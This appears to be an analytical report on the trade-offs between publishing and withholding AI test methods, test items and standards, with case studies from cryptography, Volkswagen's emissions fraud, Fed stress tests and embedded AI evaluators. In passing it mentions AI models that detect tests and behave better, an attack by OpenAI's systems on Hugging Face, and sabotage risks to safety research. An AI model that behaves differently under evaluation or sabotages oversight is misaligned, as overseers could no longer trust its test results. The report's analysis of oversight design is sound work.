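*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about the risks of relying on private evaluators, which hide some or all of how they test. It counts Scale AI, whose researchers wrote GSM1k, among them. But those researchers published their checks and scoring code, and promised to release the problems by June 2025. Outsiders could examine much of the work while the problems were still secret, and look for errors in the problems after their release.

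### How strong the evidence is for each layer

The evidence that publishing test items does harm is strong. Models reproduce public questions word for word, and the deliberate leak in *CoEval* shows that memorisation can raise a score. The effect ranges from almost nothing for the best models on GSM1k to perhaps 16 points in that deliberate leak. Even a few points can change the result if a model needs a fixed score to pass.

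Most of this evidence comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the case for hiding safety prompts depends partly on analogy. The analogy is a good one because a developer can train a model to refuse 300 known prompts at least as easily as to recite 300 answers.

The evidence against publishing test methods is much weaker. Højmark and colleagues show that describing what a grader rewards can change a model's behaviour, but only in unfinished models given a very large number of documents. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that explaining the objective could either distort a score or make it more accurate. Neither study compares a test before and after its method is published. Testers have some reason to withhold unusually revealing details, such as the exact cues an automatic grader checks for. But no experiment reviewed here shows that publishing the number of prompts,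 the grading rules or the pass mark does harm.

There is hardly any evidence that publishing the text of a standard like EN 18286 causes harm. The October 2025 draft left providers to write their own tests, so a model could memorise every clause without learning the test questions.

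## What other fields have learned from publishing or hiding their tests

No AI experiment has compared a test before and after its method became public, but other fields have published test methods they once kept secret, in one case for decades. Cryptographers have the most experience with the question and the clearest theory.

### Kerckhoffs and Swire

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret value that unlocks a particular message. If an army issues a cipher machine to thousands of soldiers, the enemy will eventually capture one. The army can't easily redesign the machine, but it can change the key every day.

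In an AI test, the method is like a cipher and the held-out prompts are like its key. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a test that works only while nobody knows how many prompts it has or how people grade the answers would be a bad test. The comparison is imperfect because using a good cipher doesn't reveal its key, but testing a chatbot on its developer's servers requires sending the prompts there. A new key also takes almost no effort to make, while somebody has to write and check 300 new prompts.

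Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to work out when secrecy does help in a 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Announcing it on a mailing list, Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, set the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity against the military one that loose lips sink ships. His answer was that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, so one has to ask which side it helps more. Hiding something works best under these conditions:

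- the hidden feature is good at stopping a first attack;
- attackers can try only a few times;
- they learn little from each attempt;
- they don't tell each other what they learned;
- defenders can change the feature between attacks.

A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier who walks over it, but not others who saw him fall. Hiding things usually works less well in software than in a forest, because an attacker can try a program thousands of times and post the results online. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls Swire's model of disclosure "semi-mathematical", since it ranks each factor as high or low without giving numbers.

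For an AI standard, the attacker is a developer who wants a product to pass without making it safe. That developer needs the text of EN 18286 to comply, so nobody can hide it from them. If the adopted version leaves providers to write their own tests, as the October 2025 draft did, the text also gives the developer little help with cheating. Inspectors and rejected applicants' lawyers can use the text to catch violations, so publishing it helps defenders much more than attackers.

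Test items meet Swire's first condition well, because a developer who has never seen the prompts can't train on them. They are less well protected against repeated attempts. Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a bank of 3,000 for each test, and a developer saves every prompt it receives and trains its chatbot on them. After three tests, the developer has seen about 27% of the bank (1 − 0.9³). If the chatbot passes every prompt it has trained on, one with a true pass rate of 80% would score about 85.4% on the fourth test, enough to clear an 85% threshold. The tester can prevent this by never reusing a prompt, but the bank will then last only ten tests.

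Swire also concluded that computer security doesn't necessarily differ from physical security. Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called this "simply wrong", and asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. Aitel's point applies to test items, because a developer who copies a set of prompts leaves the originals in place, and the tester may go on using a leaked test for years without knowing it.

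Another reader, Byrden (2004), objected to treating disclosure as all or nothing, pointing out in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that people who favour disclosure don't want to disclose everything. It is therefore quite ordinary for an advocate of openness to support publishing a test method while withholding the prompts.

### A secret cipher and a public one

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, ambulance services and operators of critical infrastructure use in many countries. ETSI published the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Midnight Blue, the security firm that later broke the encryption, describes the restrictions in its slides *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023). Only parties vetted as "bona fide" could get the algorithms, after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and manufacturers had to protect them against extraction.

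Midnight Blue extracted the secret encryption algorithms from a radio and found that one of them, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would take about 38 million years to try every 80-bit key, but only about four seconds to try every 32-bit key. The designers had deliberately weakened TEA1 so that manufacturers could export it, and secrecy prevented customers from finding out how weak it was.

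According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the flaws the researchers found would let attackers listen to police radio and send false messages in a crisis. ETSI had created three replacement algorithms and at first planned to keep those secret too. In Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the idea of secret encryption algorithms "crazy".

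ETSI's TETRA committee came to agree with Green in October 2023, two months after the researchers presented their work. Wolf (2023) reports in *ETSI Releases TETRA Algorithms to the Public Domain* that the committee reached "full consensus" on publication. The decision covered all seven algorithms, old and new, and the key management specifications, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that scrutiny of public algorithms lets people find and fix flaws before widespread deployment.

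That is more or less what happened to HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at a Dutch university and a Dutch research institute (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). They published the whole design and entered it in a NIST selection process, where it survived two years of expert review.

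In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Anthropic also released working attack code for HAWK-256, the smallest version. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code recovers a key in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed it, so no one had to replace any equipment.

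Specialists reviewed HAWK for two years after it was published and missed a serious flaw, so flaws in a published test method could also go unnoticed for that long. But HAWK's flaw was found before anyone depended on it, whereas TETRA had already been in use for more than twenty years.

Anthropic's other result is evidence against the idea that AI will now break anything public. It concerns the encryption standard AES, which has been public since the late 1990s. The model sped up an attack on a shortened version with seven rounds of scrambling by a factor of 200 to 800, but AES-128 uses ten rounds, and the attack doesn't affect any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality".

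Cheap AI analysis helps attackers as well as reviewers, so the timing of publication matters more. A standards body that releases a draft test method can invite people to look for flaws while the committee can still fix them. If it releases the method only after a law relies on it, any flaw becomes public when it is most useful to someone trying to cheat the test.

### The car that recognised its test

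Before Volkswagen's fraud was exposed in 2015, regulators in Europe and the United States relied mainly on laboratory tests to approve cars. A car ran on rollers through a sequence of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The procedure and the legal limits were public, but Volkswagen did not publish its engine software.

Volkswagen's software switched on a car's full pollution controls when it detected signs of an emissions test, such as a steering wheel that didn't turn while the car was moving. On the road, the controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted to putting such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Some AI models likewise detect signs of a test and behave better.

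Publishing the procedure made it easier for cars to detect the test, but hiding it might not have helped much, because a car on rollers has a motionless steering wheel whatever speeds the tester chooses. Carmakers also legitimately needed to know the procedure so they could design engines to meet the limits.

The public procedure also helped to expose the fraud. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from portable instruments fitted to three diesel cars. On ordinary roads, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another up to 20 times, yet both passed the official laboratory test. The contrast was convincing because the test and its limit were public.

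Regulators responded mainly by making tests harder to predict. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add driving conditions to its tests, and refused to say which ones. The EU, which had been working on road tests since 2011, phased them in from September 2017. Its rules require 90 to 120 minutes of driving, split fairly evenly between towns, country roads and motorways. The rules are public, but carmakers still don't know the exact traffic, weather or route in advance.

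Less predictable tests are also less precise. In road tests, the EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then 1.43 times, partly because portable instruments make larger errors. Drawing new prompts for each AI test also introduces error. If a chatbot's true pass rate is 80%, its score on 300 randomly drawn prompts will typically be off by about two points, and by more than four and a half about one time in twenty. A tester who draws new prompts each time should allow for this error when setting the pass mark.

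### The Federal Reserve's models

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes a scenario, then uses its own models to predict what each bank would lose. Banks with larger predicted losses must fund themselves with more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The 2026 scenario, which the Fed applied to 32 banks, had unemployment rising to 10% (Hintze, 2026, *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*).

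The Fed used to publish its stress-test scenarios and describe its models without disclosing their full details. Banks complained that this made their capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjustifiably high, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. The following May, the two sides agreed to pause the lawsuit, and the Fed promised to disclose its models in full (*Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*). In November 2025, it asked for public comment on the models and proposed requiring itself to disclose them in full every year (Federal Reserve, 2025).

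Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that feedback would make the models more reliable and that banks could plan better if they understood them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who held the job before her, had objected in a September 2025 speech that what critics called transparency was "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance". In an October 2025 statement, he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risk the models underestimate and buy temporary protection that looks good in the test but wouldn't last in a real crisis.

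Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans, and both the bank and the Fed's model predict that 6% of that would be lost in a severe recession. The bank learns from the published model that the Fed assumes losses of only 4% on another type of loan, on which the bank expects to lose 9%. If the bank switches to that type, its predicted loss in the test falls from $600 million to $400 million, even though the loss it expects rises from $600 million to $900 million.

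Randal Quarles, who held the same job from 2017 to 2021, acknowledged this danger in 2018 but thought examiners could guard against it by watching how banks' portfolios changed. That is a good answer for banks, since the Fed supervises them all year, but it would be a weaker one for AI products whose makers assess themselves and may never have an outside examiner.

Barr also worried that a yearly round of public comment would make the models rigid. American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* gives his precedent, the official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which "became formulaic and failed to capture escalating risks". The government had to take over both companies in 2008. In February 2026, after the Fed decided to leave capital requirements unchanged while it considered comments, Barr (2026) said in *Statements on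 Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the stagnation had already begun.

The objection about rigidity applies more to the comment process than to publication, because the Fed could in principle publish its models without negotiating over them. The distinction matters because the tested companies have the strongest motive to comment. Bank trade groups, for example, told the Fed that parts of its proposed 2026 scenario were "overly severe and implausible". If a standards body invited comments on an AI test, developers would probably make similar complaints, some of them justified.

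The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the vote against (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article). The Fed will now seek comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

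Part of the rule may make gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss, so a hedge against only one of them won't be enough. The rule also changes the test calendar. If the Fed always tests balance sheets from a date before it releases its draft scenarios, banks can't rearrange their assets in response.

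It is too early to tell whether Barr is right. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June 2026, banks' total capital fell less under the test than in any year since 2020. It is possible but not very likely that banks gamed the test, because the Fed had already frozen capital requirements, so they had little to gain from a better result. The Fed had also changed some of the test's assumptions. For example, it shortened the time it expects banks to need to sell certain securities in a crisis from twelve months to three.

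### Where the cases agree and disagree

| Case | What was public | What was secret | How the problem came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA | The radio standard | The encryption algorithms | Researchers extracted them from a radio |
| HAWK | The whole design | Each user's key | An AI model and a researcher found a flaw before deployment |
| Volkswagen | The test procedure and limits | The engine software | Researchers measured exhaust on the road |
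| Stress tests | The scenarios and an outline of the models | The full models, until 2025 | No clear failure so far |

Outsiders found the problem in the first three cases, and they could start more easily where the rules were public. Midnight Blue had to break into a radio before it could look for flaws, while anyone could download HAWK's design. These cases support publishing a method as long as something unpredictable remains, such as a key, a stretch of road or a fresh set of prompts.

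The stress tests support the opposite conclusion, because once the models and the scenario are public, a bank can calculate its result in advance and adjust its assets to improve it. An AI test in which people grade replies to unseen prompts is much more like the road test. But if an automatic grader looked for certain phrases, publishing its rules would be like publishing the Fed's formulas, because a developer could train a chatbot to produce those phrases.

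Case reports can't show how often secrecy works. If TETRA's hidden algorithms stopped a gang from listening to the police in 2005, the gang would not have published its failure. Suppose ten of 100 public tests and ten of 100 secret tests are badly flawed. If outsiders discover eight of the flawed public tests but only two of the flawed secret ones, public tests will look four times as unreliable. News coverage can distort the record in the opposite direction, since a secret flaw in police radios makes a better story than a mistake in a published draft. The cases are therefore more useful for understanding how publication and secrecy fail than for judging which fails more often.

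### Does a price keep out the right people?

ETSI vetted the companies that received its algorithms, and the Fed withheld its full models. None of these fields relied on a price to protect its secrets, so they offer no precedent for defending the price of an AI standard on security grounds.

A price keeps out people who think a document is worth less than it costs. Suppose a standard costs €200. A developer who expects to earn €1 million from a product that passes will buy it, whether they plan to make the product safe or game the test. A student who wants to check one clause for an essay might pay only €30, and a small charity perhaps €100. To deter the dishonest developer, the publisher would have to charge more than €1 million, which would also exclude every student, charity and honest small firm.

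Well-funded attackers are even harder to stop. Midnight Blue thought the most capable adversaries had probably obtained the TETRA algorithms despite the non-disclosure agreements, either through manufacturers in their own countries or by theft. A web shop that sells to anyone with a credit card checks its buyers far less than ETSI did.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 article in which Swire argued that the incentive to disclose something depends on whether disclosure helps security and, largely independently, on whether it helps or hurts the owner's competitive position. A standards body that loses sales when its text becomes free has a competitive reason to charge, which may be a good reason but doesn't show that free access would harm security.

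If part of a standard is dangerous, its publisher can vet readers or leave that part out. Vetting means finding out who people are and why they want the material, then limiting what they may do with it. It is slow and can fail, as it did with TETRA, but it does take the reader's purpose into account. It also doesn't require a fee, so a university team or a charity could qualify for free. It is simpler to leave out test prompts, which most readers of a standard don't need.

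The best reply is that small obstacles change behaviour even when they are easy to overcome. The research on German science books and American patent libraries found this for honest readers, and it probably holds for bad actors too. A teenager who is idly curious about toxic gases probably won't spend €150 on a standard under their own name. Purchase records might deter buyers from posting copies, especially if the publisher prints the buyer's name on every page. A paywall also keeps the official file away from programs that collect web pages to train AI models.

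All of this is true to some extent, but most of it doesn't depend on charging money. Registration on Norway's free portal also creates a record and keeps out at least simple web crawlers. Payment produces somewhat better records, because it is harder to use a false name with a credit card. If that mattered enough, a publisher could check readers' identities without charging them.

Purchase records also do little to distinguish developers who intend to game a test from those who intend to comply, because both buy the same standard and have an innocent explanation for doing so. The records would help more in tracing a leak, but only after the contents were out. If 1,000 people buy a document containing test prompts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%.

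Friction is most useful for material that would attract casual misusers but do little harm if it leaked. A quality management standard doesn't attract them. A list of prompts about poisons, with grading notes, could do serious harm after a single leak, and a €200 price would be very weak protection.

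## What AI testing programmes publish and what they withhold

Organisations that test AI systems rarely protect their tests by charging for access. Most publish their methods for free and withhold the test items. They differ more in how much of their results they release.

### Four programmes, layer by layer

MLCommons publishes only part of its AILuminate benchmark, which measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable replies to prompts on twelve kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and suicide. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 24,000 prompts. MLCommons keeps 12,000 for official tests and lets developers prepare with the other 12,000. Anyone can download and reuse 1,200 of the practice prompts.

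The hazard definitions and the grading scale are public too. A chatbot earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the rules. Lower grades depend on a comparison with freely available models. Outsiders can therefore look up what a grade means but can't repeat the official test, because MLCommons withholds the prompts and the specially tuned AI models that judge the replies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its Inspect testing software for free, along with a collection of many public benchmarks that run on it. It keeps most of its own tests of dangerous abilities private. In 2024 AISI said it also kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. That is more secrecy than MLCommons needs, and it makes AISI's results harder for outsiders to judge.

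Some of those results reach the public through the companies whose models AISI tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes and reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI therefore had a say in which findings were relevant.

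The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark tests is free to read. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. Outsiders could repeat only the public tests. If DeepSeek's models had done much worse on the private ones, outsiders could not have told whether the models had trained on the public questions or the private tests were faulty.

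Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter choose their own tests for their most capable models and report to the Commission's AI Office, including samples of test inputs and outputs. They publish a summary only as far as it helps to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive details. A journalist could request a full report under the EU's access-to-documents law, but the exceptions for commercial interests and public security would probably remove the most interesting parts.

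| Programme | Standard or guidance | Method | Items | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Free | Mostly free, but official grader withheld | Half for practice, half secret | Grades for named models |
| AISI | Some free guidance | Free software, some methods confidential | Its own items mostly secret | Selected findings |
| CAISI and NIST | Free | Free guidance | Public and private benchmarks | Reports on selected models |
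| EU code of practice | Free | Each company chooses | Samples go to the AI Office | Full report to the AI Office, limited public summary |

### Tests whose questions are dangerous

A leaked maths question only inflates scores, but a leaked biology or chemistry question may stay dangerous for decades if its wording or answer could help somebody cause harm.

Researchers can avoid publishing dangerous information by testing models on related but less sensitive knowledge. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published questions leave out the most sensitive material and serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anyone can check them for mistakes. The drawback is that a model can choose correct answers about biology without being much help in a laboratory.

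The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, is closer to laboratory work. Its 322 questions are not public. In the published results, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. Readers can tell from these scores that the questions are hard and that the model did better than the experts, but they have to trust that the official answers are correct.

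SecureBio has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment, as described in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gave SecureBio the uncut chemical and biological section of its February 2026 risk report with 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk with new ones.

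Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of that review. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked one, but readers can't rule it out.

Governments sometimes can't show a company their test questions. In 2025 the US nuclear weapons agency kept the underlying knowledge classified but gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear queries.

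Cyber tests are easier to publish eventually than biology tests. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work among the subjects of GPT-5's outside assessments. Many cyber tests use invented computer systems, so publishing them mostly spoils the test. A task based on an unrepaired flaw in real software is dangerous to publish, but much less so once users have installed a fix, and biology has no equivalent of a software update.

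Even when a test's questions are too dangerous to publish, outsiders can ask how many there are, how experts scored, and whether a second laboratory with its own secret questions got similar results. Two random rankings of five models would match only once in 120 times. If both laboratories produce the same ranking of five models, that is decent evidence that their tests measure something real, although it might only be the models' general ability.

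### Keeping the rule public and the questions secret

Practice sets let a developer see how graders apply the published rule. Larger sets give more precise scores, with a typical error of about 0.4 points on 12,000 prompts compared with about two points on 300. The tester can also compare practice and official scores for signs that the developer tuned its model to the practice set.

Rotation limits the damage from leaks, but new items take a lot of work to produce. About 35% of the school maths problems written for GSM1k failed its checks. At that rate, a tester would have to write about 460 prompts to get 300 usable ones. The traditional American bar exam spreads this work out by mixing 25 unscored trial questions with 175 scored ones, so examiners can find faulty questions before they affect anyone's score.

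Once testers retire an item, they can usually publish it. In 1979 New York passed a law requiring companies that run college admission tests to release the questions and answers afterwards. Publication can expose mistakes that experts missed. In 1981 Daniel Lowen, a Florida teenager, showed that the official answer to a geometry question was wrong on the PSAT, a preliminary college admission test. The testing company raised about 240,000 students' scores. Those who test AI models for biological risks can't rely on publishing retired items, because some will never be safe to publish.

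Vetted access works for test questions that are still in use. A university team might examine them in a secure room, under an agreement that lets it publish statistics and criticism but not the questions. The tester should also tell the public who has had access. When OpenAI announced strong results on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, in December 2024, most people didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Outsiders needed to know this to interpret the score, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

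A tester can also prove that it didn't change the questions after seeing the replies. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different code, so an auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one. If the file includes some random text, outsiders can't use the code to check guesses about the questions.

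### Evaluators inside AI companies

An independent auditor can also examine the test items, the replies and the company's private records. Apollo Research argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo said that tests of a finished model could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

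Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's reason was that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company shows this information to evaluators instead of publishing it, and the evaluators publish evidence and conclusions.

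METR's six-person team has access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. According to 春夏冬, they don't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company decides what belongs in those categories. METR can reveal that Anthropic made redactions and say whether they seem justified, as Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

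OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo's six staff have four months for their assessment. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Apollo said, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that OpenAI may request cuts even to the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

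Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. It acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not "employee-like". Transluce isn't taking payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

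| Assessor and company | Who may redact | What the assessor may disclose about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (October terms) | Anthropic, within preset categories that it interprets | That there were cuts, and whether they seem justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

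METR's role at OpenAI is to assess the company's monitoring systems and its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. There may be no standard for the whole arrangement, but Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

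A veto doesn't always lead to more redactions than a weaker right. Under older terms, Anthropic could block or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That right sounds broader than the preset categories announced three weeks earlier.

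METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could discuss and important evidence that it couldn't. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything is missing. They still can't judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Access to the private material gave reviewers more reason to disagree with Anthropic than the public report alone would have. According to 春夏冬, Jurkovic and colleagues read the unredacted risk report and thought two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four pieces of the redacted information. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low but thought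 the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators have too little to audit against. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Her objection is a good one. A financial auditor can keep a client's invoices secret because everyone can read the accounting rules. Loss-of-control risks have no settled rules, so outsiders need to see more of the evidence to argue about what the rules should be.

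### A legal test with secret prompts

Suppose a country passes a law that says "No provider shall release a general-purpose chatbot unless it has passed the test in Standard 100, 2027 edition." The standard is free to download. It defines a dangerous reply, with examples, and sets out ten topics with 30 prompts each. Pairs of people grade the replies, and a chatbot passes if at least 255 of its 300 replies are safe. The testing office also publishes 3,000 practice prompts.

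The office holds a separate bank of 3,000 secret prompts and publishes a hash of it. It keeps the prompts out of the standard's annexes, so that nobody gains a right to copy or request them. For each test, a laboratory draws 30 prompts per topic at random and runs the chatbot on computers that the developer can't monitor.

A developer's chatbot gives 252 safe replies out of 300 and fails by three. The developer receives its score on each topic and can start by asking for a recheck by new graders who don't know the original marks. They should recheck some of the 252 passes as well as the 48 failures, because rechecking only the failures could correct mistakes that hurt the developer but not those that helped it.

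To challenge a particular grade, the developer needs to know what its chatbot was asked. The office could retire the 48 failed prompts, which are 1.6% of the bank, and show them to the developer. It would show any hazardous ones only to an expert whom the developer picks and the office vets. The expert can't discuss the wording with the developer, which makes the grade harder to challenge, but this is better than allowing no challenge.

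The developer might also reasonably ask for another test, because a chatbot with a true pass rate of 87% would fail the test about 13% of the time by chance. But a chatbot with a true rate of 84%, which ought to fail, would pass about 35% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of the time if the developer could take three separate tests and keep the best result. The law should therefore limit retests and require all the results to be counted together.

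If the case reached court, the judge would need to see:

- the law and the edition of the standard that applied;
- the record of the random draw, and proof that the question file matches the published hash;
- the disputed prompts, replies, grading notes and marks;
- figures on how often the graders disagreed, and any prompts the office later withdrew as faulty.

The rest of the bank could stay secret. The judge could hear the sensitive parts in private and publish a judgment that explains the outcome without repeating the prompts. American courts have protected test questions similarly. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that Detroit Edison, a power company, did not have to give aptitude test questions directly to a union that was challenging the results. The company had offered to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice.

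If the developer thinks the pass mark of 255 is too strict or the definition of a dangerous reply is unreasonable, nobody needs the secret prompts to settle the argument.

### Is a law with secret questions fully public?

One objection is that people should be able to read everything used to judge whether they have obeyed the law. The developer can read all of Standard 100 and still not know, before the test, which 300 questions will determine whether it may sell its product.

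Great Britain's driving theory test is similar. It has 50 multiple-choice questions, and candidates must answer at least 43 correctly to pass. The government stopped publishing the live questions in 2012 so that learners would study the subject instead of memorising answers. Few people would call this secret law, because the questions cover rules in the Highway Code and other books that anyone can read. Medical and legal licensing exams also keep their live questions secret.

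The comparison with a driving test works only if the secret test items apply the public rule without adding to it. Suppose the standard defines a dangerous reply as one that gives instructions for causing harm, but the secret grading notes also fail any reply that names a toxic gas. A developer who followed the published definition could then fail. The grading rules therefore need to be public even when the prompts are not, much as learner drivers can read the rules of the road.

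There are also reasons to give AI developers better rights of appeal than learner drivers. A question about a speed limit has one correct answer, while graders have to use judgement to decide whether an AI's reply is dangerous. So many people take driving tests that a faulty question shows up in the statistics, but if only 20 companies take an AI test each year, a bad prompt could go unnoticed for a long time.

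In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim that their school district had violated their right to due process by using a private company's secret formula to score them and make decisions about their jobs. The teachers had no way to check whether their scores were right. The judge suggested that the proper remedy would be to scrap the policy, not to reveal the company's secrets. Similarly, if a regulator refused to let anyone check a failed AI test on the developer's behalf, it might keep its prompts secret but lose the power to enforce the result.
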